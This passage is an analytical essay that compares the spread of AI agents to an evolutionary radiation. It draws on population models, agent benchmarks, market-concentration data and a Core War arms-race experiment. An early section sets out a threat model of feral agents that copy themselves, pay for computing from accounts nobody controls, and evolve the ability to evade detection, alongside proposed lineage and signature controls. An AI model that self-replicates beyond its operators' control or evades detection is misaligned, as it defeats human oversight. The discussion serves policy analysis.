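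This is only one case, and the tests caught a fault that OpenAI was looking for. Shelving a release also doesn't necessarily end a lineage, since a company can still use the same training data, methods or even weights for its next model. Hendrycks would add that a rival might release something similar. Even so, the decision went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest, which is hard to explain if competition alone decides which models survive. For now, artificial selection better describes how leading models reproduce, with some unconscious selection by customers and platforms.

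### Signs that people had lost control of copying

A single escaped agent would be alarming, but it would not be evidence of a new evolutionary process. Rana and Singh suggest asking whether a system "can become a lineage". They would have regulators look at five things:

- whether the system can create new instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later copies
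- whether it has ways of changing them
- what rewards or pressures favour some versions over others
- what access it has to browsers, cloud computers and other outside resources

They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records and to give each approved variant a digital signature that the developer can revoke. These measures would make a loss of control much easier to detect. Copies with no valid signature would be a warning sign, especially if nobody had ordered them and they paid for computing from accounts that no person controlled. Most would probably belong to criminals, who have good reason to hide behind an "autonomous" agent. Investigators could check by arresting the operator or freezing the operator's accounts. If the copies kept multiplying afterwards, the operator had not been in control.

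To show natural selection, researchers would also need to follow several generations and find that some lineages left more copies because of traits they had inherited. The ability to avoid detection is an obvious trait to look for, since no legitimate owner would want it to spread. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts at control would favour this ability, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If defenders remove 99 out of 100 agents, the remaining one may have survived by luck or because it was the hardest to find.

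Boudry agrees that feral agents would be hard to eradicate, and he expects some to appear eventually. He doubts that they would be catastrophic, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and well-behaved AI could help hunt them down. The comparison with viruses is reasonable for agents that can do little more than spread, but less convincing for agents that can also earn money and rewrite themselves, since few viruses have done either.

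If people lost control of how AI agents are copied, the agents would not necessarily evolve by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that sufficiently intelligent agents might plan their own evolution, choosing what to keep and what to change as human engineers do now. That could be just as dangerous for people, but it would still be breeding, done by the agents themselves. This planned evolution might not last if there were many agents, because each could control its own copies but not what its competitors copied. AI companies are in the same position today.

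## Whether competition makes agents more varied or more alike

Competition among AI companies could push them to build more varied agents, or it could lead them all to copy the same winner. Both outcomes have parallels in nature. Finches that eat the same seeds sometimes evolve different beaks, which reduces the competition between them. But grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England. The outcome depends largely on how quickly competition weakens as competitors become less alike.

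### When a crowded population splits

Dieckmann and Doebeli (1999) model this idea mathematically in *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation*. Suppose birds vary in beak size, which determines the size of seed they eat, and medium seeds are the most plentiful. K(x), the number of birds with beak size x that the seeds can support, follows a bell curve of width σK that peaks at medium beaks. A second bell curve, C, of width σC, gives the strength of competition between two birds. It equals 1 for identical beaks and falls towards zero as the beaks become more different.

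Selection first moves the whole population to the peak, which we can call size 0, and its numbers grow until they reach K(0). Now a few birds appear whose beaks differ from the rest by y. They multiply at the rate

s = r[1 − C(y)K(0)/K(y)]

where r is the rate at which they would multiply without competition. The product C(y)K(0) is the number of competitors the new birds effectively face, and K(y) is the number their own seeds can support. They spread if the first number is smaller than the second. Putting in the two bell curves gives

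s/r = 1 − exp[−(y²/2)(1/σC² − 1/σK²)]

which is positive whenever σC is smaller than σK. In other words, the new birds spread if competition falls off faster with distance than the food does.

For example, if σK is 2 and y is 1, the new birds' seeds can support 88 per cent as many birds as the medium seeds can. If σC is 1, the new birds face 61 per cent as much competition as the medium birds do, and s/r is about +0.31. If σC is 3, they face 95 per cent as much, s/r is about −0.07, and they die out.

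When σC is the smaller width, birds on either side of the peak do better than birds at the peak, so the population splits into two groups. This split happens only after the population has converged on the peak. Similarly, even if developers today mostly build programming agents, agents could still become more varied later.

Interbreeding can prevent a population from splitting. In the version of the model with sexual reproduction, random mating always held the population together, because large-beaked and small-beaked birds kept producing medium-beaked young. The population split only after birds evolved a preference for mates like themselves. Developers who borrow from one another's agents might similarly blur the differences between those agents. But developers can choose what to borrow, so borrowing is a weaker obstacle to divergence in software than interbreeding is in birds.

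When the model is applied to agents, types of work take the place of beak sizes, and customers' spending takes the place of seeds. Suppose customers spend the most on programming. If the common agent can only write code, an accounting agent avoids most of the competition and can spread. But if the common agent is a general-purpose one that does accounting almost as well as programming, the accounting agent still faces most of the competition. This is the case where σC is 3, and the accounting agent dies out unless it has some other advantage.

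The advantage needn't be large. With these numbers, the accounting agent would break even if the same spending could support about 7 per cent more agents of its kind, perhaps because it costs less to run. The comparison is rough because competition in the model is mutual, whereas a general agent can take an accounting specialist's customers but the specialist can't take the general agent's programming customers.

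A related model, from De Blasio and De Blasio's *Dynamics of competing species in a model of adaptive radiations and macroevolution*, covers a whole radiation. It represents each species as a point on a plane whose axes are two bodily traits. New species appear close to their parents, and the more neighbours a species has, the more likely it is to go extinct. A cluster of similar species grows until it is wider than the range of strong competition. Species at its edges are then less likely to go extinct than those in the middle, and the cluster splits.

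In De Blasio and De Blasio's simulations, nearly all the splits between lineages come early. Even very different species compete a little, as plants of every shape compete for light, and this weak competition adds up as the number of species grows. When they removed it, new lineages kept appearing. Agents of every type also compete for computing power and their customers' money, so most of the basic designs might appear early for the same reason. A general agent that competes for every type of work would add to the competition between very different agents and could end the branching sooner.

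### Specialist agents against general ones

*AgentSLABench* (2026) provides the most dramatic evidence for specialists. Agents designed for a particular job succeeded every time on three of its five main tasks, while the general agents failed every time on four, including online shopping and travel. But the general agents' score of zero on writing code suggests that they lacked something basic, such as the right format for tool requests. They were simple loops, like ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. ReAct is also listed as the benchmark's specialist in answering factual questions, so the two groups aren't cleanly separated.

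Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, made a fairer comparison by keeping the base model the same. They tested ten models on search, programming, reasoning and tool-use tasks, first with only the tools for that type of task and then with the tools for all types at once. Scores were mostly 10 to 30 per cent lower with the full set. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 48.4 to 45.0.

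Some models got better at searching when they had more tools. In one case, an agent used a tool for searching Hugging Face's catalogue to find a model that would otherwise have taken several rounds of web searches. So a general agent loses some performance by having a wider range, but the extra tools sometimes help. These models date from 2025, and the loss may be smaller for current ones.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested newer models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Even when running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general agent that he also used unchanged on mazes and command-line tasks did worse than an agent designed for these games. The specialised agent's scaffold only organised the work differently, for instance by controlling when to restart a level, and gave it no extra information about the games.

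Rodionov then moved that one job, restarting after a lost game, from the general agent's model to a short script. This closed roughly 34 to 60 per cent of the gap. The general agent already had the relevant rule in its instructions but hadn't used it reliably. If so much of a specialist's lead can come from one short script, the developer of a general agent can easily copy the script, and the specialist's niche may not last.

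Specialists are safer when their advantage is hard to copy. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a general programming agent four scientific tasks, each with a published model trained for it. The specialist models were better than the agent's base model at three tasks: estimating galaxy distances from images, recognising the stretches of DNA that switch genes on, and predicting how RNA folds. On the fourth, a set of astronomy questions, the base model had overtaken the specialist model, which the agent was best off ignoring.

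But the agent in this experiment used the specialists as tools rather than competing with them. It had to find the right one and write the code to run it. Specialised models may therefore survive as parts of general agents, even if they have no customers of their own. Counting agents would then overlook the variety among their tools. Using tools like these was also unreliable. About 54 per cent of the variation in scores came from repeating the same set-up, so a test that runs each agent only once could easily rank the wrong one first.

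*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, calls the trade-off between range and performance pervasive. The newer experiments broadly support this, but they measure scores rather than sales, and a customer may accept slightly worse accounting from an agent that also answers emails and books flights.

In some markets, customers value difference for its own sake. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) uses the example of Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Suppose one chatbot says "salmon" 80 per cent of the time and "swordfish" the rest. Two players who both use it will give the same answer 68 per cent of the time, so each scores in only 32 per cent of rounds. A player whose chatbot says "snapper" 70 per cent of the time and otherwise gives an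 invalid answer would score in 70 per cent of rounds, even though that chatbot is worse when judged alone.

Raghavan proves that stronger competition leads to more variety in a game of this type, and he finds the same pattern when language models play Scattergories. He restricts the result to markets that penalise similarity, such as art or advertising. Many agents do work that carries no such penalty. If two agents calculate the same correct tax bill, neither is worse off for matching the other, and a different answer would probably be wrong. I expect competition to produce more variety among agents that write advertisements than among agents that reconcile accounts.

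### Shared protocols and concentrated markets

Shared protocols make new agents cheaper to launch. A small company that adopts the Model Context Protocol can connect its agent to thousands of existing tools. But its rivals can connect to the same tools, so having them no longer makes an agent distinctive. Li and colleagues used this protocol to offer every tool to every model.

USB similarly made it easier to sell new kinds of computer accessories, from microphones to desk fans, while making their plugs identical. A shared protocol could likewise increase the variety of tools while making the agents that use them more alike. It could also spread a shared weakness, since the fall in scores that Li and colleagues measured affects agents that have to choose from a long list of tools.

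Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A market with four equal companies scores 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the concentration index for companies that sell access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to a market of 2.2 equal-sized companies becoming one of 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13 per cent within 18 months. The paper calls the market "moderately concentrated", using the American merger guidelines of 2010. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains that the 2023 guidelines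 lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market to 1,800, which the index still exceeds.

The trend also depends on what researchers count. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Measured in dollars, the index for companies rose by 72 per cent, from about 2,000 to 3,400, while the index for individual models barely changed. The leading models changed quickly, but mostly within the same few companies. Only 35 per cent of the ten highest-earning models were still in the top ten after 12 weeks, compared with 80 per cent of the ten highest-earning companies.

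*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives a much lower figure for organisations that work on models, equivalent to 360 on the usual scale, but still describes the supply chain as highly concentrated. Its index counts links between organisations, not sales, so it shows that a few organisations have most of the connections but gives little information about who gets the money.

Those figures concern models, while the clearest evidence on agents comes from programming. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts changes to public code on GitHub that carry an agent's name. By 2 November 2026, Claude Code accounted for 83 per cent of them, and the top three agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Replit Agent, for 94 per cent. At the end of August, Amplifying (2026) had put these shares at 77 and 91 per cent. Over those two months, the number of agents it could identify rose from 22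 to 30.

The number of programming agents was therefore growing while one agent's share of the visible work also grew. The figures are less precise than they look, because Amplifying counts different things for different agents. For example, it counts the changes Codex proposes but every checkpoint Replit Agent saves. The figures also leave out private code and unsigned work. Still, the pattern looks more like one successful species with many rare relatives than a radiation into equally successful forms.

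### Arms races

Agents face competitive pressure from other agents as well as from customers. Agents that attack computer systems put pressure on defending agents to improve, and those improvements make old attacks useless. Biologists call this Red Queen evolution, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. This part of the Cambrian analogy most needs testing, because Parker's theory attributes the variety of Cambrian animals to an arms race.

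Selection for speed acts more strongly on rabbits than on the foxes that chase them, because a rabbit that loses the race dies while a fox only goes hungry. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs named this the life–dinner principle in 1979. Attacking and defending agents can also face unequal pressure, since a failed attacker can often try again with little loss, while a defender's first mistake may expose all of a company's data.

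Attackers and defenders can use the same base model and many of the same tools. A security team can also run an attacker's program against its own systems to find the weak points. An improvement on one side may therefore reach the other in days. Foxes and rabbits cannot exchange traits this way, so attackers and defenders are less likely to become as different as predator and prey.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Sakana AI staged an arms race between programs. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. A warrior wins by crashing its opponents while it keeps running. It can scatter harmful instructions through the memory, search for its opponents or copy itself.

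A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and altered old ones. Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-designed warriors. Together, these specialists defeated or drew with 96 per cent of the human designs, but on average a single specialist did so against only 28 per cent, so most of them were good at beating one opponent and poor against the rest.

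The researchers then ran the arms race 96 times, from different starting warriors. In each round, the system evolved a new warrior to defeat the earlier winners. The warriors became better at fighting human-designed warriors they had not faced before, and the best one shown in the paper defeated about 80 per cent of them. Evolving against a growing list of opponents produced generalists, unlike the earlier training against one opponent, which had produced specialists.

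The warriors from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they beat, though the effect was weak and appeared only when the researchers pooled many runs. The warriors' code did not become more alike. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects, where different genetic changes led to organs with the same function.

Some new forms did appear, including a warrior that combined copying itself with scattering harmful instructions, which are usually separate strategies. But the search method was designed to keep a range of different warriors in its archive, and performance dropped when the researchers removed that feature. The variety within each run therefore came partly from the design of the search, not just from the arms race.

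Each new warrior also fought opponents that could no longer change, whereas foxes and rabbits both keep evolving. There were 77 per cent fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A when new warriors had to beat up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one. Companies that keep testing their defences against old attacks may avoid similar cycles.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) explain in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that when one player's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in cycles, which limits novelty in such contests. They expect more lasting innovation where many parties interact in different ways, and where crowding pushes agents towards resources that others have neglected.

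Parker's Cambrian seas had many predators, prey and hiding places, so they would fit that description better than Core War does. An arms race among agents would probably produce more variety if their targets varied too. Attacking a hospital's records and manipulating an automated trader require different skills. If every defender runs the same software, attackers have little reason to differ.

### Chance, convergence and shake-outs

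If agents are going through something like the Cambrian explosion, most of the early ones should disappear. Gould thought that chance largely determined which Burgess Shale animals left descendants. He argued that an observer at the time could not have predicted which would survive, and that replaying the history of life from the same starting point would produce different survivors. In a replay, *Pikaia*'s relatives might die out, and vertebrates might never evolve.

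Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had described many of the Burgess Shale fossils, replied in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) that different lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions to the same problems. If one lineage had died out, he argued, another would probably have produced something similar. Sabre-toothed predators, for example, evolved both among cats and among South American relatives of the marsupials.

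These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gould's argument is strongest about which lineages survive and Conway Morris's about which forms appear. Kumar and colleagues' 96 runs, a small-scale replay of this kind, give both men some support, since the warriors' behaviour became slightly more predictable while their code stayed different. For companies that build agents, survival might depend on chance even if nearly every survivor uses the same loop of model and tools.

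However, similarities between agents are weak evidence for Conway Morris's view, because developers copy each other. The evidence would be stronger if a dozen teams with no access to existing agents all came up with the same scaffold.

The prediction that most early agents will disappear is also too easy to satisfy, because it would come true even if developers abandoned products at random. If they abandon 30 per cent of the remaining products each year, about 34 of the first 100 agents will be left after three years and about three after ten.

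Economists have studied the same pattern in young industries and call it a shake-out. Steven Klepper traced the American car industry from its beginnings in the 1890s. The number of manufacturers peaked at a little over 270 in 1909. By 1941 only nine were left, although the industry was selling far more cars.

Klepper attributed this to the advantages of size. Suppose a research project costs $50,000 and saves $10 on every car. It pays for itself within a year at a company that makes 10,000 cars a year, but takes 50 years to do so at one that makes 100. Large companies therefore cut their costs faster, prices fall and small companies leave the industry. Early entrants have had longer to grow, so they tend to survive. Klepper's theory doesn't require a sudden invention or an outside shock to start the shake-out.

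The variety of cars fell too. In 1900 American companies made more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol ones, but by the 1920s nearly all new cars ran on petrol. This resembles the extinction of body plans that Gould described. Range, fuel and price could explain the shift to petrol, and luck might have contributed.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* describes the falling concentration among sellers of language models as consistent with Klepper's work. Falling concentration fits the early stage, when new companies are still arriving, but concentration rises in a shake-out. The paper has better evidence that a shake-out might come next. The cost of training a leading model has risen steeply while the price of using one has fallen, so companies need more and more customers to recover their costs. OpenRouter's dollar figures might be an early sign of that shake-out, although they cover only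 OpenRouter's customers.

### What happened to the early agents

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two popular agents of 2023, are a first test of whether early agents die out. AutoGPT's developers formed a company and rebuilt the project as a platform where users assemble agents from ready-made blocks. They kept the original program available as AutoGPT Classic. Yohei Nakajima, who wrote BabyAGI, archived the original in 2024 and reused its name for a new experimental framework for agents that build themselves.

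Neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI is a simple case by the standards of palaeontology. The name AutoGPT survived while the design changed, and the old BabyAGI survives only as a file that people can still copy. Neither became the standard agent. The three programming agents that led Amplifying's figures in November 2026 all came from companies that developed their own products. That comparison is a little unfair to AutoGPT, which was meant to do any task, not just programming.

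OpenClaw is only about a year old, so its long-term fate is unknown. In February 2026 its creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after OpenClaw as an open-source project. If OpenClaw declines, its ideas could continue in OpenAI's products without any of its code, and nobody could trace the descent from the code alone.

Abandoned software can also come back. Netscape's web browser lost most of its users to Internet Explorer in the late 1990s, but the company had published its code in 1998. Volunteers and employees used that code to build Firefox, which later won a large share of the market. Trilobites, which died out about 252 million years ago, cannot return when conditions improve, and living animals such as crabs cannot acquire their eyes.

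Developers can revive part or all of an agent. Claude Code, for example, now keeps a task list much like BabyAGI's. Its developers may have borrowed the idea, or it may be obvious enough that several people had it separately. Agents that use commercial models are harder to revive exactly. Anyone can download the 2023 version of AutoGPT, but it won't run in quite the same way once OpenAI withdraws the version of GPT-4 it relied on.

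These cases show why counting discontinued products would be misleading. A project can end while its design spreads, as when a company hires the developer and adopts the ideas. Another project can keep its name and users after its developers have replaced everything else. Researchers would have to record separately what happens to the product, its code and its design.

### Telling a radiation from a shake-out

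An evolutionary radiation and an industry shake-out can both begin with many new entrants and end with few survivors. The two processes differ in what the survivors are like and how those survivors compete.

| Evidence | If agents are radiating | If it is an ordinary shake-out |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the survivors | Different basic arrangements persist in different types of work | One arrangement replaces the others |
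| Market shares | Each type of work has its own leader | The same few companies lead everywhere |
| Switching by customers | Mostly between agents for the same work | Often from specialists to general agents |
| Best predictor of survival | How well an agent suits its niche | The size and age of the company |

Data on how customers switch between agents are especially useful because they show how wide competition is in Dieckmann and Doebeli's model. Suppose the maker of a general agent halves its price. If programming agents lose a third of their customers and accounting agents lose almost none, competition is narrow and there is room for specialists. If both lose a third, competition is wide. The spread of companies' spending across types of work would give the width of the resources.

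OpenRouter's data are close to what researchers need because they show what customers pay and when they switch models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* uses the data to calculate that only 36 per cent of applications used two or more models in the latest month, so most customers weren't dividing their work among several models. But this figure counts applications rather than types of work, and a customer who switches models may keep the same agent. Researchers would need similar records from companies that sell agents, with a label for each job.

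Researchers would also have to compare companies of similar size. Anthropic can afford to keep developing Claude Code whether or not its design is the best, while a better agent from a company with five employees may fail for lack of money. If large companies' agents survived at the same rate whatever their design, Klepper's explanation would be enough. If a radiation were under way, companies with agents suited to neglected types of work should last longer than others of the same size and age.
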